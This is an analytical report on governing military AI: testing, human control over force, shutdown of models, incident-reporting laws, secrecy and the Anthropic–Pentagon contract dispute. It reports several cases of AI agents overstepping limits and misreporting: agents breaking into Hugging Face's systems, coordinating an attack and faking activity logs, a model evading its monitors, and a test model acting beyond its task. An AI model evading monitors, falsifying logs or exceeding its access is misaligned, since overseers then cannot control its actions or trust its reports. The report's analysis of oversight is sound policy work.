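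Both sides would have to repeat the work whenever the developer changed the model. A fixed set of automated trials could probably run within the Pentagon's 30 days, but exercises with real staffs could not. The ministry would therefore have to limit a new model to low-risk work until it had finished the exercises. It would also need people who understand both kinds of test, and DOT&E had 45 civilian posts in January for all the weapons it oversees.

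## Human control and the power to switch a system off

Even good tests miss some failures, so people also need to keep control of an AI system once it is in service. The governments that signed the safety declarations and the ministries that wrote the defence principles agree on this, but had different ways of losing control in mind.

### Two meanings of control

At Bletchley and Seoul, governments feared a model that acts against its developers' intentions, while defence ministries feared a weapon acting, or a recommendation being followed, without a commander's judgement. In the military case, the software may work as its developers intended and an attack may still go ahead without anyone responsible having really decided on it.

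Either kind of control can fail while the other holds. A drone ordered to attack any vehicle that approaches a base at night might follow that order exactly and hit an ambulance. Its developers would find no fault in the model, but no officer decided to attack that vehicle. In another case, a headquarters assistant might recommend sound targets, which officers check carefully. Overnight, it finds an administrator's password and uses it to read another department's files because they would improve its answers. The commander still judges each strike, but nobody authorised the model to read those files.

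| | Control of the model | Control over force |
|---|---|---|
| Who should have it | The developer and whoever runs the model | The commander and the weapon's operators |
| Typical failure | The model exceeds its instructions or hides what it is doing | An attack happens without real human judgement |
| Main safeguards | Testing, monitoring and withholding the model | Human judgement and a way to disengage the system |
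| What they can miss | An obedient model that people trust too much | Misbehaviour outside the task that operators are watching |

The American and NATO principles of governability cover some of the items in the left-hand column because they apply to any unintended behaviour. They work best when the system has one visible job. An operator will notice a drone flying off course, but may not notice an AI assistant reading the wrong files while it produces good reports.

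In the Seoul commitments, the companies made no explicit promise about being able to shut down a copy of a system that a customer has already installed. They also promised nothing about whether an officer has time to think before approving a strike.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must also review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack.

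The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has never had a clear definition, as the Arms Control Association points out. There is a reasonable case for leaving it flexible. Suppose a ship's radar first picks up a missile 20 kilometres away, travelling at 700 metres a second. The crew has less than 30 seconds, too little time to deliberate over every incoming object. The captain exercises judgement earlier, when deciding whether to turn on the automatic defences, where, and against what. The same arrangement would be far too loose for a weapon that spends six hours over a town looking for lorries, so a single fixed rule would probably be wrong for one of them.

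But a standard that fits every case is also hard to violate. If the Pentagon decided that one decision in the morning was an appropriate level of judgement for the six-hour search, critics could disagree, but they couldn't show that it had violated the standard. A more useful standard would specify, for each type of weapon, what the operator must know, how long they have to decide, and how much time and territory a single decision can cover.

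The term "autonomous weapons" also causes problems. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, calls the lack of agreement on its meaning a critical gap, though the remedy in the title is only an update. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. Software that only proposes targets doesn't meet this definition, even if it influences far more attacks than any single drone does. Having an officer click "approve" can therefore keep a system out of the strictest review, even if the officer adds little judgement.

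A subcommittee draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, dated May 2026, would close much of this gap. The Pentagon would have a year to revise the directive and its related policies to cover AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, including software for developing targets and matching weapons to them. It would have to sort systems by mission, autonomy, human role and the consequences of failure, and set rules for each category on approval, testing, training and override. It would also need a procedure for quickly returning a system to service after a material change to its model or data.

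The draft's requirements for intervention and override must be "realistic and combat-effective", and the Pentagon would not have to suspend any current operation while it wrote them. But the Pentagon would have to report to Congress twice a year until the end of 2032 on which systems it had approved, restricted or suspended. These reports would give lawmakers some idea of what officials think "appropriate" means in practice.

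The White House wanted the directive rewritten much sooner. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and update the directive within 90 days (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). The deadline fell on 3 September, so the 2023 text may no longer be current.

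### What the Senate committee proposed

Days after the president's order, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its own draft of the 2027 defence bill. It would write the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, along with the directive's review process. Commanders and operators would also have to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The Arms Control Association lists what the systems would need:

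- supervision by human operators
- a way for people to intervene or terminate an operation
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
- enough monitoring data for the people in charge
- records of the data and logic behind target selection
- compliance with international law, treaties, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy.

The committee would also set up an internal repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, separate from any duty to report incidents to outsiders. Near misses are valuable because they reveal a weakness before it kills anyone. If a drone locks on to a school bus but loses the target because of fog, its operators learn as much about the fault as if it had fired, without anyone being harmed.

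Putting these requirements into a statute would matter even if the standard stayed vague. The directive is only department policy, so the president can order a rewrite and the Pentagon's waiver board could presumably set it aside, but neither can do that to a statute.

O'Shaughnessy and Oyer say the text would effectively override the president's order by blocking the removal of humans from the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. They credit Senator Mark Kelly, a former Navy combat pilot, though the text largely follows a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons and takes substantial parts from one of Kelly's. "Blocking" seems too strong, because a weapon can have a supervisor, an off switch and good records without anyone approving its individual attacks. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI.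 It was mostly trying to keep people answerable for autonomous weapons, which can be done even with many more of them in use.

The requirements also give people more control over force than over the model. Monitoring data helps only if it shows what the system is doing, and GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade its monitors in testing. Records of target selection have a similar weakness if the software is a language model, because its written explanation for choosing a building may not describe what led to the choice. An investigator would also want the raw inputs and the exact version of the model, so that others could rerun the case.

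The firmest part of the text would categorically prohibit using AI and autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The ban is narrow, however, and the committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to also ban AI from nuclear targeting. A president who believed an AI system's false warning of incoming missiles and ordered a launch would not breach the ban, because a person would have made the decision.

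### The final 2027 defence bill

The committee's draft went to the full Senate as *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), with one section on policy for autonomous weapons and another on human oversight of the use of force. A vote to end debate and take up the bill failed on 14 July, with 46 senators against and 50 in favour, short of the 60 needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

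On 8 December, the House committee released what it called the final text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). One section covers autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels. Another covers deputy directors for the Pentagon's operational test office and the availability of the office's annual reports, which it took offline in August.

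It remains unconfirmed whether the Senate committee's rules on human control will survive. The House Armed Services Committee's bill runs to 4,110 pages, and *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026) deals mainly with the bill's effects on the Space Force. The Senate released a version on the same day, and the two still differed, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). Congress had not passed either version. Smith notes that it has passed a defence authorisation bill every year since 1961, so some version will probably become law, but until then the committee's rules are a proposal.

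### Why a human approval step can fail

A rule that a person must approve every target sounds like a strong guarantee of control. How much it achieves depends on how many mistakes the person catches. With N nominations, an error rate e and a share c of errors that reviewers catch, the number of wrong targets they approve is:

N × e × (1 − c)

In a hypothetical example, software nominates 1,000 targets, of which 2%, or 20, are wrong. Careful reviewers catch 80% of the errors and approve 4 wrong targets, while rushed reviewers catch 30% and approve 14.

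| Invented case | Nominations | Wrong | Share caught | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review | 1,000 | 20 | 80% | 4 |
| Rushed review | 1,000 | 20 | 30% | 14 |
| Better software, rushed review | 1,000 | 10 | 30% | 7 |
| Five times as many nominations, rushed review | 5,000 | 100 | 30% | 70 |

A human approved every target in all four cases, so an official who asked only whether a human was in the loop would get the same answer each time.

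The third row shows that more accurate software can lead to a worse outcome if its review is rushed. The error rate has halved, but more wrong targets get through than when careful reviewers checked the original software. To make up for the rushed review, the software would need an error rate below about 0.6%. Reviews could easily become rushed in practice, because a force that gets more accurate software has a reason to spend less time checking it.

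The last row is probably closer to what armies want AI for. If ten reviewers each work an eight-hour shift, they have nearly five minutes per nomination when there are 1,000 nominations, and less than one minute when there are 5,000. Nominations increase fivefold, but the number of wrong targets approved rises from 4 to 70.

Reviewers miss errors because of automation bias as well as time pressure. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion too readily, either by overlooking evidence against it or by not looking for any. In the example, reviewers see 49 correct nominations for every wrong one, so they could easily get into the habit of agreeing with the software. Someone who approved everything without looking would be right 98% of the time and work faster than anyone who checked, but would catch no errors. Giving this person five minutes per target instead of one may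 not help, because they aren't using the minute they have.

A supervisor therefore can't judge the reviewers by how often they agree with the software. It is better to mix in some nominations known to be wrong, which no one will act on, and count how many the reviewers reject. This gives a direct estimate of c. If the estimate falls below an agreed level, the unit can cut the number of nominations or add reviewers. The unit should also check how many correct nominations the reviewers reject, since they could catch every error by rejecting everything.

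Even careful reviewers may miss an error if they rely on the same information as the software. The technology scholar Kevin Baker, whom O'Shaughnessy and Oyer quote, makes a similar argument about the American strike on the school in Minab, Iran. In his account, Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, used old information. The school had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound until 2016 at the latest, and "people failed to update a database". An officer who checked the target against that database would have found a match.

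A careful review can lose much of its benefit when reviewers rely on the same faulty data as the software. Suppose that 10 of the 20 errors in the invented example come from an outdated database that the reviewers also use. They catch 8 of the other 10 errors but none of those from the database, so they approve 12 wrong targets instead of 4. Reviewers can catch such errors by checking a source that the software didn't use, such as a recent photograph or a call to someone who knows the area. The Senate bill has a section on sourcing requirements for AI outputs, which could help if it lets reviewers see where a nomination came from and how old the information is.

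Human approval is still useful. Four wrong targets are much better than 20, and a named officer who has to sign for a strike may take more care than one who doesn't. But a rule that requires only the signature doesn't set a minimum for c, the share of wrong targets the officer catches, and c is likely to fall under pressure.

### Switching off the model as well as the weapon

The UK AI Security Institute's October 2026 account of a model's unauthorised actions in a test shows why a shutdown duty must cover the model as well as the weapon. Suppose a model on a headquarters server plans flights for a squadron of drones and starts to exceed its instructions. Grounding the drones stops them from attacking, but the model keeps running with whatever passwords and network connections it had.

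To stop the model, staff would have to end its sessions, withdraw its access, halt any other programs it has started, and then find out what it had already changed. If a military force runs copies on several networks, somebody has to know where they all are. Switching off the model won't recall a missile in flight, so the weapon needs its own means of disengaging.

The developer of a public model can usually cut off a user from its own servers. On a closed military network, the developer may have no connection to the model at all, so the ministry needs staff with the authority and ability to shut the model down at any hour without waiting for the supplier. These staff shouldn't have to rely on the model's own account of what it is doing. Independent logs of network traffic and file access are harder for the model to influence. Permissions that expire every few hours would also help, because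 the model would lose its access unless a person renewed it.

The Senate bill treats these problems separately. It has sections on autonomous weapons and the use of force, one on using AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) "at scale and speed", and one on security standards for those agents. A flight-planning agent that never fires a weapon could therefore meet the security standards and still have no one assigned to turn it off.

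People may also be afraid to use an off switch. If the squadron can no longer plan its flights without the model, shutting it down during a battle could get people killed, and an officer who only vaguely suspects a problem will probably leave it running. Manual control is a useful fail-safe only while people still know how to do the work. The Senate bill would have the Pentagon assess how AI affects the skills that troops retain. A squadron could test its own skills by planning a day's flights without the model about once a month.

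## Disclosure and outside scrutiny under secrecy

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to explain their safety work to outsiders, while the defence principle of traceability mostly concerns what a military's own staff can find out. When a company supplies a classified system, secrecy rules may forbid it to tell the public much about the model. Under the Seoul commitments, the company would then share the details with its own government, which may also be the customer.

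### Two audiences

Suppose a logistics model sends fuel to the wrong base. If the system is traceable, staff can work out which data and which version of the model produced the order. The ministry can follow its traceability principle in this way without telling the public anything. A company could also publish a long and honest safety framework that doesn't help staff trace the error.

The British version of the principle affects how engineers build a system. CDEI, the government body that helped to write the principles, says in *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022) that the means of understanding a system must be an explicit part of its design. This is more specific than anything the Seoul commitments require.

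Under commitment VII, a company can withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". It isn't clear whether the proportionality condition applies to both exceptions or only to the commercial one. If it applies only to the commercial one, a company could withhold any information that would increase risk, however slightly. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* called the promise "limited" because of these exceptions.

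There is no specific exception for state secrets, but a supplier could usually argue that describing a classified system would increase risk. The supplier should then inform "trusted actors" instead, but only "as appropriate", and it can inform a body appointed by its home government rather than the government itself. Commitment VIII is easier to keep under secrecy, because a company can say that outsiders tested a model without saying what they found. However, the wording is how outsiders are involved, "if at all", so a company can also keep the commitment by admitting that none were.

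### The home government as adviser and customer

When an American company sells a model to the Pentagon, its home government is the buyer. That government may also advise on the company's thresholds under commitment II and receive the confidential findings under commitment VII.

Suppose tests show that a new model can break into the control systems of power stations. An official responsible for public safety might advise a low threshold and a delay. A cyber command might want the model immediately and the finding kept secret, so that foreign operators don't strengthen their defences. The company hopes for another contract, so it has a reason to prefer the cyber command's advice. The threshold could then end up higher than it otherwise would have been, even if everyone acts in good faith.

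But the Pentagon, as a customer, also has good reasons to want to hear bad news. It would suffer if a model hid its actions or a foreign spy stole the weights, so its interests are close to the public's on those risks. The two sets of interests conflict most over dangerous abilities that the armed forces want to use. Excluding defence officials from the process entirely would also lose knowledge that few others have, especially about nuclear weapons.

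In October 2026 the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began designing a system for AI companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks to the government. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence chairs the task force and that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build the reporting system. A senior official of a department that buys frontier models will therefore decide how the developers of those models report failures. One of those developers, Anthropic, is in an open dispute with the department.

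This is strong evidence that a conflict of interest exists, but not that anyone has abused it. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, also helps lead the task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The system's design is still undecided. A civilian agency could, for example, receive the reports first and keep them from officials who negotiate contracts. The Seoul text allows for this by mentioning an appointed body.

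The conflict is weaker for an American company that sells to the British defence ministry, because its home government isn't the customer. But Britain may not want the company to share details of British operations with the US government.

### What the incident laws require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a "critical safety incident" in almost the same words. The texts in AGORA and from the New York State Senate cover four kinds of event:

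- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to elicit this.

A Senate bill would require companies with defence AI contracts worth at least $100 million to report to the Pentagon, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026).

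| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Senate contractor bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Proposed |
| Events covered | The four kinds above | The four kinds above | Security incidents such as stolen weights, material vulnerabilities and worrying model behaviour |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | 72 hours for security incidents, seven days for the rest |
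| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The Pentagon |

Both states also require a company to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The public learns little from incident reports, which California and New York both exempt from their public records laws. California will start publishing anonymised totals in 2027 and New York in 2028, but both will omit anything that would compromise national security. Johnson (2025) pointed out that Californians won't learn which models were involved.

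The states also set a high threshold for reporting. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026, about 1,200 of them found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local. Some faked parts of their activity logs. A California official nevertheless told lawmakers that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That is debatable, because the exclusion covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. A better argument for not reporting is that nobody was hurt and the deception may not have materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

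In October, three federal agencies published voluntary practices with a much lower threshold. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that they cover significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. They also cover near misses. One of Anthropic's test models submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live government website after a practice form failed to load. This looks like the kind of incident the agencies describe, though it injured nobody.

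The practices don't treat an action as a control incident if an adversary's instructions were the primary cause. This exclusion makes sense in a laboratory but would be hard to apply in a war. If a model sends a convoy down the wrong road, investigators may need weeks to find out whether an enemy planted the instruction in an intercepted message.

Less is known about how armed forces report AI incidents among themselves. The law firm Wiley wrote in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (June 2026) that no federal programme comprehensively monitored AI incidents. A House subcommittee had proposed one for the Pentagon, but Congress has not enacted it. The programme would cover any event in which an AI system causes or could foreseeably cause unintended harm, leaves its approved guardrails or performs materially worse. Its scope would be far broader than that of the state laws,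 but the reports would stay inside the department.

### An incident on a classified network

Suppose a frontier model on a classified Pentagon network plans routes for supply drones. The model deviates from its instructions, and a drone hits and injures a soldier. On the wording of both state laws, the developer should report this as a loss of control that caused bodily injury. The laws exclude lawful federal activity from their definition of catastrophic risk, but this kind of incident doesn't have to meet that definition to be reportable.

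The developer may never learn of an incident, however. Both laws require the developer to report incidents, but neither requires the Pentagon to tell the developer about them. If the developer does find out, the details will probably be classified, and federal secrecy law takes precedence over a state's reporting rules. SB 53 also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. Its redaction provision covers the documents that companies publish, not incident reports, so there is no obvious way to file a partial report. New York's exceptions cover universities and a research consortium and don't mention defence, but a state can't authorise anyone to reveal federal secrets.

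The states probably require no report if the model hides its actions from Pentagon staff and nobody is hurt. Deception is reportable only if it is aimed at the model's developer, and on a closed network the people monitoring the model may all work for the Pentagon. A commander's mistaken but lawful strike on a building the model recommended as a target wouldn't normally be reportable either, because the model did not escape anyone's control.

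An event on a classified network can be legally reportable, but a state will rarely hear about it unless the Pentagon releases the basic facts. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* also invites members of the public to report incidents confidentially, but a soldier who used the portal to send classified details could still be prosecuted. The House proposal would give service members and contractors a protected reporting channel with procedures for classified information. Its protection for contractors is weak because it rules out adverse contract action only "on the basis of that report alone".

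California might also miss some incident reports, because it can let companies comply by following an equivalent federal standard and its law doesn't require them to send the state copies of their reports. New York can also accept a federal standard, but it would still require copies. If California accepted a future version of Michael's system as equivalent, companies could report some incidents only to a defence official.

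### The military case for secrecy

Suppose a drone's recognition software fails only on vehicles under one kind of netting, which make up 1% of the vehicles it encounters, so its failure rate is 1%. If a public report names the netting and the enemy puts it on half of its vehicles, the failure rate rises to 50%. The enemy could do this in a week, while the army might need months to retrain and retest the software.

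Publishing a flaw in civilian software also helps attackers, but it lets millions of users protect themselves, whereas the public can't repair an army's drone. Even good results can be sensitive. If a ministry announces that its model can find flaws in a certain type of radar, the radar's owner will start looking for them.

None of this justifies keeping everything secret. An enemy may find a weakness without help, and the army's operators and allies need to know about it. Officials can also classify a report because it is embarrassing, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the reason was embarrassment or security. Hoefer observes that a candid report may show what engineers knew and when, which would help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as someone trying to prevent the next incident. A supplier might therefore welcome classification as protection against legal action.

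### Overseers with access to secrets

Congress has the strongest powers. Its defence and intelligence committees can see classified material, summon officials, cut budgets and change the law. LawAI, a legal research institute, calls the annual defence bill one of Congress's most powerful tools for shaping AI policy. The 2026 act required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI and develop a standard framework for assessing the models it uses.

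But a committee has few technical staff and needs to know what to ask. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) lists questions for defence officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians. A lawmaker who gets a worrying answer in a closed session can't normally repeat it to voters.

Britain's Parliament has less access to secret material. Its Defence Committee can question ministers but doesn't routinely see such material. The Intelligence and Security Committee does, but it mainly oversees the intelligence agencies, and the prime minister can keep sensitive passages out of its reports.

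The Pentagon's inspector general works inside the department and can examine classified programmes. This access is well suited to investigating AI incidents, because investigators can compare officials' reports with the system's logs. The defence secretary can stop an inquiry on national security grounds but must explain the decision to Congress. The inspector general can only recommend changes, and the president can dismiss whoever holds the post. President Trump dismissed the previous inspector general in January 2025, along with more than a dozen other inspectors general.

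The British defence ministry's ethics panel has much less power. CDEI, which helped create it, says the panel scrutinises the ministry's approach and provides "constructive challenge" but is "advisory only". It could persuade the ministry to drop a bad policy early, when changing course is easy, but it can't stop a system from entering service.

An evaluator with a security clearance can test the ministry's version of the model, which others usually can't. But a clearance doesn't give the evaluator the right to start a test or publish the result, and whoever grants the access can also restrict it. When the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. Mission Local adds that they agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or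 how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. A ministry could impose similar limits and also classify the report. It would help if evaluators could agree the scope in advance and send any objections directly to a legislative committee.

### Facts that could be public

A ministry could decide what to publish by considering what an enemy would do with each fact. The name of the netting fails this test immediately. Several other facts would usually pass:

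- whether independent testers examined a system before it entered service, and whether they objected
- how many serious incidents occurred in a year, in broad categories
- whether the ministry suspended any systems, and for how long
- which office is responsible for investigating
- what caused a fault, once engineers have corrected it everywhere.

Even totals can reveal sensitive details or mislead readers. If only one squadron uses AI, an enemy who sees a count of two serious incidents can tell which squadron had them. The ministry could combine figures from several years or wait before publishing. It should also explain the figures, because a rise from five incidents to 20 may only mean that staff have started reporting near misses.

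After a serious aircraft accident, the US Air Force normally runs a safety investigation, in which it can promise witnesses confidentiality, and a separate legal investigation, which produces a public report. A similar arrangement for AI would let engineers speak frankly while the public still learned that an accident had happened and roughly why.

Companies could disclose more as well. The Pentagon already names many of its AI suppliers, so a supplier would give away little by saying whether its thresholds apply to the military version of its model, whether that version had its own risk assessment, and who checked it.

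## Supply contracts and the dispute over any lawful use

No law requires a defence ministry to follow an AI company's safety limits. The EU's AI Act excludes military systems, and ministries made no commitments in Seoul. A company's usage policy sets rules for what customers may do with its models, but it binds a ministry only if the ministry accepts it in a contract. If the ministry refuses a limit, the company has to drop it or lose the sale.

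A model keeps the refusals a company has trained into it, whatever the contract says. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes three layers of protection in Anthropic's commercial model, Claude: its training, safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and the usage policy. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has a weaker second layer, which only records a risk score for each prompt and can't block anything. Anthropic can't see the scores.

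### How companies dropped their bans

The large developers once avoided most of these disputes by refusing military work. OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company deleted those words but kept a ban on developing weapons. Meta barred military uses of its Llama models until November 2024, when it made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors. After staff protests over Project Maven, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed that promise in February 2025.

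By July 2025 the Pentagon had signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work was already looser than its public one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but not lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

### The January 2026 memorandum

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued the AI strategy memorandum that set the Pentagon's 30-day target for adopting new models. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) reported that the memorandum redefines "responsible AI" under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The Pentagon had used the term to mean putting its five ethical principles into practice. In the memorandum it means using models that give objective answers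 and have no usage policy that could limit lawful military uses.

The memorandum gave Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, 180 days to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. That period ended on 8 July. Such a clause lets the customer use a model for any lawful purpose, even one the supplier's policy forbids. For example, the Pentagon may use the model to choose targets for air strikes despite a ban in the supplier's policy, as long as the law doesn't forbid it.

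Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a law firm's guide for contractors, warns that allowing any lawful use creates tension with common commercial safety guardrails. It suggests that some companies may need a separate product for the Pentagon. The memorandum's Barrier Removal Board can also waive rules on testing, certification and contracting unless a statute requires them.

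A supplier that accepts "any lawful use" doesn't break a Seoul commitment by doing so, because the commitments concern severe risks and let each company decide which uses to forbid. But the supplier does give up a safeguard. If its estimate of residual risk assumed that the customer would follow the usage policy, it has to redo the estimate without that assumption.

### Whether the 2020 principles remain in force

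The military AI ethics principles probably still apply formally, because the memorandum doesn't repeal them. But they are only department policy, so the waiver board could presumably waive them.

According to a Defense One article, the memorandum could cause confusion. It doesn't explicitly withdraw what the article calls the Pentagon's preference for "meaningful human control", so commanders might interpret that phrase differently or ignore it. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons instead uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is no clearer.

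The principles offer a supplier little protection even if they are in force, because "any lawful use" refers to law and the principles aren't law. If the Pentagon connected a language model to an armed drone without testing it for that job, it would violate the principle of reliability, which requires testing within a defined use. But it might not violate any statute, and the clause would then allow it. A supplier relying on the principles would need the contract to quote them, preferably in the version that existed when both sides signed. Otherwise the Pentagon could later change or waive them without the supplier's agreement.

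### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic's limits didn't trouble the Pentagon at first. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the company received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing Claude's place on GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most but kept the two on autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance.

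Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Hegseth on 24 February 2026. According to the court's undisputed account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns "understandable", and said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

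The Defense Production Act threat matters for commitment IV, under which a company withholds a model if it can't bring the risk below its threshold, because that promise assumes the company is free to withhold it. The Pentagon never carried out the threat, so no court has decided whether the act could override a company's decision to withhold a model.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* quotes his offer to help the department switch providers without disrupting military operations. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company, even in work unrelated to defence.

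Hegseth signed the formal determinations on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received the designation letter the same day. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) interpreted the letter as much narrower than Hegseth's announcement, covering customers' use of Claude only as a direct part of their contracts with the department.

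### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

| | Section 3252 of the defence procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Includes manipulating a product to deny its function |
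| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |

In California, Judge Lin ruled that the designation, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's ban, was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She found that the government's whole rationale came from a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after the announcements of 27 February. Michael had warned of backdoors and of Anthropic disabling Claude during an operation, but undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems.

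Lin also thought the government hadn't behaved as if it feared sabotage, since it had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security, had kept negotiating, and was still discussing work with Anthropic's Mythos model. But her ruling doesn't oblige the Pentagon to use Claude. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal. A week later Michael said Anthropic was "still" a designated supply-chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026). He was right, because the designation under the 2018 act remained.

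The Washington court had refused in April to suspend that designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. In September the court ruled for the Pentagon. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports the majority's holding that the 2018 act requires no bad motive, because its definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority reasoned that even if Anthropic can't change a model already in service, it shapes each new version through training, and the Pentagon can't use AI that stays "trapped in amber".

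The different definitions explain much of the disagreement, and the Washington judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower one. The definitions don't explain why the courts also disagreed about motive. The Washington majority found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of its views on AI regulation. Lin's account seems stronger on this point. Michael wrote in his own memorandum that the risk was "potentially manageable" at first and grew partly because of the company's hostility "through the press". The refusal may well have been enough to end the contract, but it doesn't fully explain why the Pentagon went much further.

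Judge Henderson dissented in Washington. She argued that "manipulate", which appears in the act beside words such as "sabotage", should cover only deceptive, subversive conduct, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

Her warning also applies to the Seoul commitments. Under commitment III, a company explains the safeguards that keep a model's risks within its thresholds, and a common safeguard is training the model to refuse. On the majority's reading, a company that trains a model not to help with certain cyberattacks could be manipulating it to deny a function that the Pentagon wants. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped government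 users from completing tasks. The Pentagon could accept safeguards against severe risks, and probably would accept many of them, but the ruling doesn't require it to treat them differently from other limits.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Morse bases this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive. These cases are suggestive, but they may have little in common with a dispute over military procurement.

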